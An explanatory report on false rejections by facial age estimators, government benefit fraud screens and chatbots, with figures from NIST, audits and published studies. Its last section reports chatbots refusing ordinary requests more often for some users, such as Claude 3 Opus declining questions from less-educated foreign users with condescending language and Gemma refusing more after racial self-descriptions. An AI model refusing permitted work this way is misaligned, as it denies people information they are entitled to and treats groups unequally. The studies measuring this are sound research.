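Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported in February 2026 that an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest error yet for South Asian women, 2.5 years. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes falling error rates and smaller gaps between groups in the May results. It gives the lowest rate of minors passing at T = 25 as 1.7 percent, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog. The table above shows a lower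 rate for Regula, 0.3 percent, so the two figures probably cover different mixes of ages or photos. NIST updated the results again on July 29.

### Errors in both directions

An estimator that overestimates ages in one group and underestimates them in another will wrongly admit some children from the first group and wrongly block some adults from the second. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years in every group, and a website sets T at 25.

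| Average estimate for the group | 17-year-olds who pass | 28-year-olds challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4% | 15.9% |
| 2 years too old | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 2 years too young | 0.04% | 36.9% |

The website challenges 28-year-olds who look young almost eight times as often as those who look old, while 17-year-olds who look old are more likely to get through than those who look young. A company that checks only whether minors get through could conclude that its software works best for people who look young, even though it challenges adults in that group most often.

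In its tests, NIST found large differences of this kind among minors. The next table shows how often 17-year-olds passed at T = 25, by region of birth, for four algorithms submitted in 2025.

| Algorithm | Girls: East Africa | Girls: East Asia | Girls: East Europe | Boys: East Africa | Boys: East Asia | Boys: East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
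| Innovatrics | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |

Girls passed more often than boys in every region, but the region with the highest pass rate depended on the supplier. Dermalog's algorithm passed East European girls more often than East African girls, while Innovatrics' did the opposite. Older software could be far worse, with one 2023 algorithm passing 84 percent of 17-year-old boys from West Africa and 6 percent of those from East Europe.

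The May 2026 results for an Entrust algorithm fit the same pattern among adults. Biometric Update reported that the algorithm wrongly put 12.8 percent of men below the age threshold but only 6.0 percent of women. Software that gives higher age estimates for female faces lets more girls through and challenges fewer women.

### Age estimates for asylum seekers

Overestimating a child's age is a missed harm at an adult website but a false rejection in an asylum system, where the child loses protections meant for children. *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes how children misjudged as adults in Britain can be made to share a bedroom with unknown adults, detained or forcibly removed. Underestimating an adult's age puts the adult among children in a care home or a school.

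The British Home Office is testing facial age estimation throughout 2026 and plans to use it at the border in 2027. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a leaked internal report from April 2025 on tests of seven algorithms with 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photos. The best supplier's software tended to overestimate minors' ages, and on average it judged 17-year-olds to be over 18. For men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was twice that of other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough to make a 14-year-old look like an adult. In 2025, officials questioned the ages of more sub-Saharan Africans than of any other group.

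Errors at the border could be larger still. The tests included only about 500 people with photos from their first meeting with officials, and those photos were "routinely worse" than later ones. The Home Office researchers could not tell whether poor estimates came from the photos or from the effects of trauma and travel on people's faces.

The Home Office has since chosen a German supplier, Cognitec, though it is unclear whether Cognitec was the best performer in the leaked report. Lighthouse Reports analyzed NIST's April 2026 data and found that, with a threshold of 18, Cognitec's software mistook more than a third of 16-year-olds for adults in good photos and more than two-thirds in border photos. A higher challenge age reduced these errors for everyone but widened the relative gap between groups. At 18, the software was more than twice as likely to mistake a 16-year-old from West Africa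 for an adult as one from Eastern Europe, and at 24 it was more than ten times as likely. Cognitec replied that its software's bias is low compared with that of similarly accurate software and often results from poor images.

The Home Office told the journalists that when people's age is uncertain, it will always treat them as children until a further assessment. This resembles OpenAI's rule, but being treated as a child gives an asylum seeker more protection and a ChatGPT user less access. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) sets out a similar policy that officers already follow. If someone claims to be a child but has no documents, officers may treat them as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanor "very strongly suggest" an age well over 18.

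Even so, officers make many mistakes. They classed 1,885 people as adults in the second half of 2025, and 17 percent of them turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Better software might reduce these errors by making overconfident officers think again. The Home Office describes the software as a way for officers to test their judgment while still making the final decision.

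But the promise protects a child only when the officer is in doubt. If the software estimates that a 16-year-old girl is 21, the officer may no longer be in doubt, and she would lose that protection. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that people tend to trust a computer over their own judgment. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on a Home Office committee on age assessment, suspects that the department dissolved the committee to avoid its criticism of the plan.

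### Indigenous Australians and disabled people

Australia paid for a large trial of age checks, the Age Assurance Technology Trial, before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The trial's conclusions about Indigenous people are hard to reconcile. *Part A*, the main report, found that systems performed "broadly consistently" across groups, "including Indigenous populations". *Part D*, the volume on age estimation, describes the underrepresentation of Indigenous people as a challenge that vendors are only beginning to address. It also reports that some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults and women near the age limit.

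Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analyzed data from the age assurance trial and found the estimates less accurate for people with an Indigenous or Southeast Asian background. Young people were more likely to pass as over the age limit, and older people were more likely to be taken for minors. Average accuracy across all users could easily look consistent even if the results were worse for a small group.

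Age checks are likely to wrongly reject some people close to the age limit. In tests, about 8.5 percent of 16-year-olds failed the check although they were old enough, according to *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

There is hardly any evidence on how well age checks work for disabled people. NIST (2026) breaks down its results by age, sex and region of birth, but not by disability. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that reanalyzed the data from the Australian trial, says the trial produced no evidence about disabled people either. A condition that affects growth or the shape of the face could plausibly raise or lower an age estimate, but without measurements nobody can say how far or for whom. OpenAI has not published results for any group, so it is also unclear whether its software mistakes adults with learning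 disabilities for teenagers more often than other adults.

### A fallback that needs a face

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. ChatGPT's selfie check partly does, because an adult whose late-night habits resemble a teenager's may still look like an adult. But the selfie check can fail in the same ways as identity verification, such as when the software finds no face or the user can't pass a liveness check. If Persona estimates age from the selfie, an adult who looks 16 may fail again.

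The fallback is weaker on websites that first estimate age from a face, because a second selfie repeats the test the person has just failed.

Users who show an ID avoid the age estimate, but they may still have to take a selfie. Persona checks that the selfie matches the photo on the ID, so a person whose face has changed through injury may be unable to pass. OpenAI says that people who can't take a selfie can use an ID instead, although in Italy Persona may ask for both. The ID must be valid and readable, and it must show the user's face clearly.

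Some of the people whose ages are often misjudged by estimation software are also less likely to have an identity document. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* reports that the Australian trial found infrastructure gaps affecting document checks in many First Nations communities. An Indigenous adult whom the software mistakes for a child may therefore have no easy way to correct the error.

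### The case for treating doubtful users as minors

OpenAI adopted its default under pressure over child safety. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating how the company's chatbots affect children and teenagers, and that families have sued over deaths, including a teenage boy's suicide. OpenAI also planned to allow erotic content for adults, which made a reliable gate more important, but it has postponed that plan indefinitely. The company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict.

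The strongest reason for defaulting to the teen version is that people notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful admission, which is the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for denying access by default. An adult in the teen version can usually prove their age, but a 14-year-old in the adult version has no reason to complain and may not recognize the danger. OpenAI cites research showing that teenagers differ from adults in how they perceive risk and control impulses. An adult in the teen version can also still use most of ChatGPT, so the inconvenience is often little more than taking a selfie, though that is a real burden for people who don't trust the company with their face.

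However, the default protects only minors whose age the system is unsure of. If the 12 percent figure is right, the system classifies about one in eight minors as adults. Some teenagers also avoid age checks. PPC Land reports that daily use of VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, more than doubled in Britain after age checks became mandatory there in July 2025. OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it has not published how many more adults this would put in the teen version.

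## Fraud screens

Banks, payment firms and welfare agencies screen payments and claims for signs of fraud. Unlike a selfie check, a fraud screen usually uses records the person being screened never sees, and it can cut off money they already live on.

### How a screen chooses whom to flag

The simplest screens apply fixed rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. Some rules compare two sets of records. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax agency, pays child benefit to families who live in the United Kingdom. In 2024 it started asking the Home Office to check its list of recipients against airline passenger data, and anyone who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks was flagged for possible investigation.

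Other screens learn from past cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to check requests for advances from people waiting for their first regular payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the process in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model estimates the probability that a request contains fraud or error. If the score exceeds a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The caseworker is not told that the model sent it. The outcomes of these reviews go back into the training data, so the model can also learn to repeat the caseworkers' mistakes.

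An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of fraud because it flags whatever differs most from the usual pattern, such as a customer's first transfer abroad.

All of these methods can flag honest people. California's unemployment agency compares each applicant's details with Social Security and driver's license records. An applicant can fail for using a middle initial where the license has the full middle name, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. Many applicants also wrote the day before the month in their birth date, as people do in much of the world, and the agency sent them to manual review until it improved the form. Several claims from one address may come from a fraud ring, or from a hostel or a house that three families share. A bank that compares each payment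 with the customer's past spending has little to compare against when the customer is new or has a thin credit file.

Fraud screens can wrongly flag people with irregular income when pay records cover long periods. Suppose an employer reports that a worker earned $2,600 in a 13-week quarter. The worker earned all of it in the first four weeks, then lost the job and claimed unemployment benefit for the other nine. A rule that spreads the pay evenly finds $200 of income in every week, including the nine in which the worker truthfully reported none, a mismatch that steady work would never produce.

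### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. Its screen catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 15 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent, so the screen stops more than five honest people for each fraudster. Catching every fraudster would raise that share only to 17 percent, while flagging half as many honest claims would raise it to 27 percent.

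Now suppose that 10,000 of the claims come from recent immigrants, who commit fraud at the same 1 percent rate. Suppose also that their names often differ between records, so the screen flags 15 percent of their honest claims. It flags 1,485 honest claims and 90 fraudulent ones, so fewer than 6 percent of the flags in this group are correct. Immigrants make 10 percent of the claims but receive 25 percent of the false rejections. The agency could easily overlook this, because the share of correct flags among all claims falls only from 15 to 13 percent.

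### What happened in five government screens

Much of the detailed evidence on fraud screens comes from governments, because auditors, courts and parliaments can make them disclose their results.

| Screen | Method | Number flagged | Later found legitimate | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment benefit, 2013–2015 | Programmed rules, often with no human decision | 53,633 fraud cases | 93% of the computer's own findings, in a state review | Reforms in 2017, payout in 2022 |
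| California unemployment benefit, December 2020 | A contractor's search for suspicious characteristics | 1.1 million claims | About 600,000 | Several weeks |
| Dutch childcare benefit, from 2013 | Machine learning, then officials | Unclear | Tens of thousands of parents wrongly accused | Years |
| British benefit advances, 2024–25 | Machine learning, then caseworkers | Unclear | Unclear | One day (median) |
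| British child benefit, August–October 2025 | Matching with travel records | 23,794 claims | 61% of closed cases | Up to several months |

**Michigan.** In October 2013 Michigan replaced the staff who judged suspected fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). As far as the public record shows, MiDAS followed programmed rules and did not learn from data. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 cases and an error rate of 93 percent, but Associated Press (2017) makes clear that this rate covers only the cases the computer decided. According to Government Technology, the state acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people while it ran without human backup, sometimes over claims dating back to 2007. Staff had some part in about 28,000 further findings, which had a lower but still significant error rate.

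People accused of fraud had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Many never received a notice. Judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to the state's auditor general (Michigan Public, 2016). They sided with the agency in 21 percent of cases that did not involve fraud, and the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

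Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, accepted that computers could be more consistent than human adjudicators, but told Michigan Public (2015) that the state's search for fraud was too broad. MiDAS stopped deciding cases alone in August 2015. According to Bridge Michigan, in 2017 the state agreed to reform the system, and the payout came in fall 2022, nine years after the launch.

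**California.** In December 2020 California's unemployment agency had a fraud consultant review nearly 10 million claims, then stopped payment without warning on the 1.1 million the consultant flagged. To restart their payments, people had to pass a new online identity check, which had the problems described under identity verification. Laurel Carter, a claimant from Berkeley, told LAist she had been unable to complete it. Those who passed went several weeks without benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the agency could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying them.

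The agency had already made a similar mistake with bank accounts. In September 2020 it directed Bank of America to freeze 344,000 debit cards that carried benefit payments but had no plan to unfreeze those of legitimate claimants, according to an audit published by the California State Assembly.

**The Netherlands.** From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The authority also kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted in 2014. The data protection regulator found that these records still covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with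 dual nationality* (2020).

The model only selected cases for review. Officials then examined the highest-scoring claims and hastily marked many as fraudulent, according to a law blog reproduced by the AI Incident Database. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), Dutch News' summary of the parliamentary inquiry, reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud and told to repay thousands of euros. The model can't account for all of the harm, since officials, lawmakers and courts had supported or tolerated a harsh fraud policy. Human review did little to protect parents when the reviewers were also suspicious of the people the model flagged.

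Deleting the nationality field would not necessarily have solved the problem. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a seemingly neutral detail, such as a postal code, can correlate with nationality and stand in for it. NL Times reported that a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### The British model for benefit advances

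DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is one of the few published attempts by an agency to measure whom its fraud model flags. It compares groups by how likely the model was to refer their requests to a caseworker and how likely the caseworker was then to refuse them. In the table, a value of 2 means twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral led to refusal |
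|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem concerns older people. The model referred those aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as the comparison group, yet caseworkers refused a much smaller share of their requests. People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

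Referrals led to refusal about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the share of requests that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved was also about 2.3 times as high for non-UK nationals. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate of fraud in a group's requests does not mean that its real members are dishonest. Honest members whose requests are flagged still have to find the extra evidence.

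Referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to end in refusal, which suggests that the model refers couples too often. DWP still counts the results for couples as good because both ratios are below 1, which is a lenient test.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that DWP had shown the IMA that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor, and concludes that the citizens the IMA protects face no increased risk. But DWP's own figures show a large disparity for non-UK nationals as a whole, and a model can produce such a disparity without using nationality, as the Amnesty example shows.

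DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about the others. An internal analysis from February 2024 had also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The assessment gives ratios between groups but not the share of all referrals that proved legitimate, which can only be estimated roughly. DWP found the model 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection, and put fraud and error at between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or at most 7.5 percent. If fraud is about as common by number of requests as by value, at most 22 percent of the referrals were fraudulent and at least 78 percent were legitimate.

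A false rejection here usually does little harm. Half of the approved requests that the model had flagged were paid within a day or so, and DWP judges that the model raises "minimal" concerns about unfair treatment. But this median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and other flags at DWP have had much worse effects. Stevens's *Risky business* describes claimants whose whole Universal Credit payment stopped after DWP classed them as a high fraud risk. One member of Parliament had heard from 29 constituents in this position, and the longest suspension had lasted 11 months.

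### How a record match stopped child benefit

HMRC's child benefit screen chose its cases by comparing two databases, without machine learning, yet it caused more disruption than the advances model. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the screen went wrong when HMRC expanded it after a successful trial.

Travel data can include planned trips that people never took. One mother lost her benefit over a flight she never checked in for because she was in the hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. People from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast but came home through Dublin and across the land border seemed, in the data, never to have returned.

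During the 2024 trial, experienced staff first looked for signs that each matched person still had a UK job. This check removed 12 percent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone, although it could not help self-employed people, who are not in the payroll system. Of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC then suspended, 61 percent proved ineligible.

When HMRC expanded the screen in August 2025, the experienced staff were unavailable, so it used temporary workers. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which nobody at HMRC had planned or at first noticed. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended each person's payments. For trips to most European countries, it sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

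Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament that the agency had closed about 23,700 cases by July 27, 2026, and confirmed that about 14,400 of the people were eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 people (90 percent) were eligible, compared with 61 percent overall. The errors disproportionately affected people there, whose way of traveling was ordinary but locally unusual.

HMRC began fixing the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It brought back a simpler payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone and later backdated their payments. It had settled 76 percent of eligible people's cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. It could not tell the auditors how long people had waited on average to be paid. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

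### People who give up

A false rejection appears in an agency's records only if the person proves they were eligible. An eligible person who never receives the letter, can't find the documents or gives up looks the same in the records as a caught fraudster.

HMRC's monthly figures suggest how much this can matter.

| | End of December 2025 | End of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed eligible | 12,800 | 13,700 |
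| Ineligible | 1,000 | 9,600 |
| Still open | 10,000 | 500 |

At the end of December, only 8 percent of the people whose cases HMRC had closed were ineligible. In the next two months it closed about 9,500 more cases and found about nine in ten of the people ineligible. In the letter, Marks does not explain the jump. The National Audit Office notes that HMRC ends the payments of people who do not respond, so many of these people may never have answered. Some had no doubt moved abroad and had no reason to reply. Others may have been eligible. By July, after some people had asked HMRC to reconsider, the number it counted as ineligible had fallen to 9,300.

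Such assumptions can greatly change an estimate of fraud. California's unemployment agency suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in its regular program during the pandemic, but it counted as suspect every claimant who had not confirmed their identity when asked. Many had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and others may have tried and failed to submit their documents. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

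In the same period the agency rejected 3.4 million claims, nearly all because identity documents had not arrived or had not been processed in time. Each of its field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78 percent of them won. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than the roughly 94 percent who did not, so the 78 percent can't be applied to everyone who was rejected.

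In the invented example, the screen flagged 4,950 honest claims and 900 fraudulent ones. If one in five of these honest claimants gives up and the agency counts them as fraudsters, it will report 1,890 frauds, more than twice the actual 900. It will also believe that 32 percent of its flags were correct, when only 15 percent were.

Comparisons between groups can even show the reverse of the truth. Suppose half of the 1,485 wrongly flagged immigrants give up because the forms are harder for them, but only one in five of the other wrongly flagged claimants does. The agency will then count 53 percent of its flags on immigrants as correct, compared with 32 percent for everyone else. Immigrants, whom the screen treats worst, will look the most dishonest, and a model trained on these results will learn to flag them more often. DWP's assessment has a similar weakness, because it counts every request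 that a caseworker refused as a correct referral, including any from honest people who could not supply the evidence.

An agency's estimate of savings can magnify the error. When DWP finds a mistake in an existing claim, it counts both the money already overpaid and the further overpayments it would have made over an assumed period (DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025)). That is reasonable for a real overpayment, but if an agency applied the same method to an eligible person who had given up on their claim, it would count months of benefits it owed as savings.

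### The agencies' case

Welfare agencies lose a lot of money in overpayments. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 percent of its spending on benefits, and £9.9 billion in 2025–26, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). These figures include honest mistakes, and much of the loss in Universal Credit comes from people not fully declaring their earnings, savings or a live-in partner.

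Weak checks can also attract organized crime. California's agency suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in temporary federal programs that lacked the basic safeguards of its regular program, and auditors estimated that $810 million in fraudulent claims used prisoners' names. In Britain, fraudsters made about 100,000 false claims for advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, before DWP tightened its controls. The machine learning model accounts for only a small part of the improvement since then. In a letter titled *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Schofield credits the wider set of controls with preventing much more fraud, but says DWP has no program of random checks that would measure fraud in advances exactly.

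Both British agencies argue that without a screen they would have to demand proof from everybody. In the invented example, the screen leads to checks on 4,950 honest people, while checking everybody would affect 99,000. The argument is strong, but it depends on the screen being better than chance, which an agency has to measure. DWP's largest review program selects existing Universal Credit claims mainly by simple rules, and 20 percent of those it reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with 24 percent in a random sample. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, because it looks for larger errors, while the random sample counts errors as small as 10 pence.

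The argument also justifies asking some people for proof, but not necessarily stopping their money before they can answer. HMRC had defended immediate suspension by pointing to the 61 percent of people in its trial who proved ineligible. Since March 2026 it has given people a month to respond before it suspends payments, and has restored the payroll check at the start. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process, the claimant was ineligible, a higher share than in the 2025 expansion. Most of the 4,100 new enquiries were still open in late July, however.

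## Chatbot refusals, dialect and language

A chatbot's refusal usually does less harm than a suspended benefit, because the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but it can still keep them from information they need. In tests, some chatbots refused more often when users stated a particular identity. Dialect alone rarely had this effect, though one leading model of 2026 refused to explain everyday Iraqi words. In African languages, answers too poor to use are a more common problem than refusals.

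### Where a refusal comes from

A request to a chatbot can be blocked at three points. Many services first run the prompt through a guardrail model, a classifier that sorts text into safe and unsafe. If the score for "unsafe" exceeds a threshold, the service refuses the request before the chatbot writes anything. If the prompt gets through, the chatbot may still refuse, because its developers trained it to decline certain kinds of request. Finally, a classifier may check the finished answer and block it, even if the prompt looked harmless.

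Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 77 percent of cases, the model replied without doing what was asked. In another 2 percent, an error message showed that a separate safety filter had blocked the exchange. The models complied at least partly with the rest. The researchers used a programming interface, and consumer apps may add more filters.

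Any of these checks can fail closed. In *AFRIGUARD*, a study of chatbot safety in ten African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of asking a model to classify a prompt, one of which included the rule "When genuinely unsure, prefer UNSAFE". An operator can also apply stricter rules to some users, as OpenAI does in the teen version of ChatGPT.

The repair depends on where the refusal arises. Retraining a chatbot to be less cautious won't help a user whose prompt never reaches it.

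### How training can put dialect at a disadvantage

African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary, is scarce in language models' training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues that found it in only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major collections. Automated filters meant to remove toxic or low-quality text had discarded a disproportionate share of the dialect. The remaining text gives a model few ordinary, harmless examples of it to learn from.

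The people who label training examples can introduce a second bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on several popular sets of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators labeled fewer African American English tweets offensive, so part of the error came from the labels. These classifiers were built for social media posts and were much simpler than today's guardrail models, but guardrail models also learn from examples that somebody has labeled safe or unsafe.

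The chatbot's own training usually involves a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines how likely the reward model considers it that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

Probability that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

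If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores the one in dialect half a point lower, it gives that answer a 38 percent chance of being preferred, instead of 50 percent. Training pushes the chatbot toward higher scores and so away from the dialect.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and in the English typical of white Americans. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4 percent lower on average for the African American English texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. Such scores could teach a chatbot to avoid writing in the dialect, but the study doesn't show that the chatbot will refuse people who write to it that way.

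### When users say who they are

A chatbot's refusals can depend on how users describe themselves. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested this by opening conversations with invented introductions, then making requests that ChatGPT refused only some of the time. ChatGPT refused to give censored information more often to younger people than to older ones, to women than to men, and to Asian Americans than to other ethnic groups. Refusals also varied with the user's favorite football team, and were more frequent for Los Angeles Chargers fans. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times.

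In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The study became widely known only after a January 2026 conference presentation, which MIT News covered in *Study*, but the models it tested are from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of questions the models refused.

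| Person in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, highly educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Only Claude 3 Opus refused some users more often, and only those who were both less educated and foreign. It refused less educated Americans and highly educated foreigners about as often as people who gave no biography. GPT-4 hardly refused anyone.

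Some of the refusals by Claude 3 Opus cited safety. It declined to tell a Russian villager which bombs release most of their energy as heat, although it answered correctly when given no information about the user. Others had more to do with condescension, such as one in which the model declined a technical question because it seemed to lie outside the person's experience of life in a small village. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of them.

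The Russian villager's biography was in broken English ("I speak English but not fancy, yes?"), which may have contributed to the result. But nonstandard English alone doesn't explain it, because one of the less educated Americans, a Texan, also wrote that way ("I ain't got much book learnin'"), and refusals for that group did not rise.

Haq and Saldías separated identity from wording more deliberately. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to write one-sentence completions of about 2,200 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In three versions of the task, the user wrote in standard English and described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no description but wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English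 or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The models produced more than 24,000 usable responses.

Qwen refused nothing. Gemma's results were as follows.

| Instruction | Self-description | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | None | 4.5% |
| African American English | None | 5.4% |
| Singlish | None | 0.8% |
| Standard English | Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Standard English | White | 20.7% |
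| Standard English | Black | 28.9% |

Any self-description raised the rate more than fourfold. The fairest test of race compares the last two rows, where the instructions differ by one word. Changing "White" to "Black" added 8 percentage points to the rate.

Haq and Saldías attribute the increase to safety filters that react to racial terms, but their counts give this explanation limited support. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses they classed as refusals were outright refusals, including 15 after the description "White" and seven after "Black". Nearly all the other Gemma responses in this group were requests for more information, such as the full prompt, which is an understandable reaction to an unfinished sentence. But the openings were identical in every version, so the self-description did affect whether the user got an answer.

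Other research also suggests that the names of social groups can set off refusals. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a legitimate task. Refusals were most common on the collection of posts that named the most social groups. Mixtral, for example, refused 32.5 percent of requests on that collection but 3.7 percent on another. The collections may have differed in other ways too.

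Users who state their identity can therefore get more refusals, but only from some models. None of these studies tested a 2026 flagship model. The effect could matter more as assistants store personal details from earlier conversations, because a user who once mentioned their race or schooling might be refused more often long afterward. Both Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Haq and Saldías raise this possibility, but neither tested it.

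### When users write in dialect

Haq and Saldías conclude that phrasing an instruction in African American English or Singlish brought refusals close to zero, but this is a reduction only relative to the versions in which users described themselves. Without a description, Standard English prompts were refused 4.5 percent of the time and African American English prompts slightly more often, at 5.4 percent. The difference is 19 more refusals in 2,201 prompts, which could easily be chance. The "near zero" figure for African American English comes from a statistical model that adjusts for how readily each prompt provokes a refusal.

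Singlish had a lower rate than standard English, but the experiment can't show that the dialect was responsible, because it used only one Singlish instruction and one in African American English. The researchers drafted both with AI help and checked them against linguists' descriptions, but didn't have native speakers write them. Another Singlish sentence might have worked less well for reasons unrelated to dialect, such as how clearly it asked for a completion. The sentence openings stayed in standard English, so the experiment didn't test a whole conversation in dialect.

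Answers to the dialect instructions were also slightly more negative about the people they described than answers to standard English were. The gap was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish, on a scale from 0 to 1. Haq and Saldías interpret this as lighter filtering and ask whether it gives dialect speakers franker information or less protection.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports notable refusals from only one of the models it tested, Llama 3.1 8B. When that model was asked to compare texts in standard and African American English, it refused 11 percent of the time for each dialect. Because every prompt contained both dialects, the equal rates are weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone who used only one.

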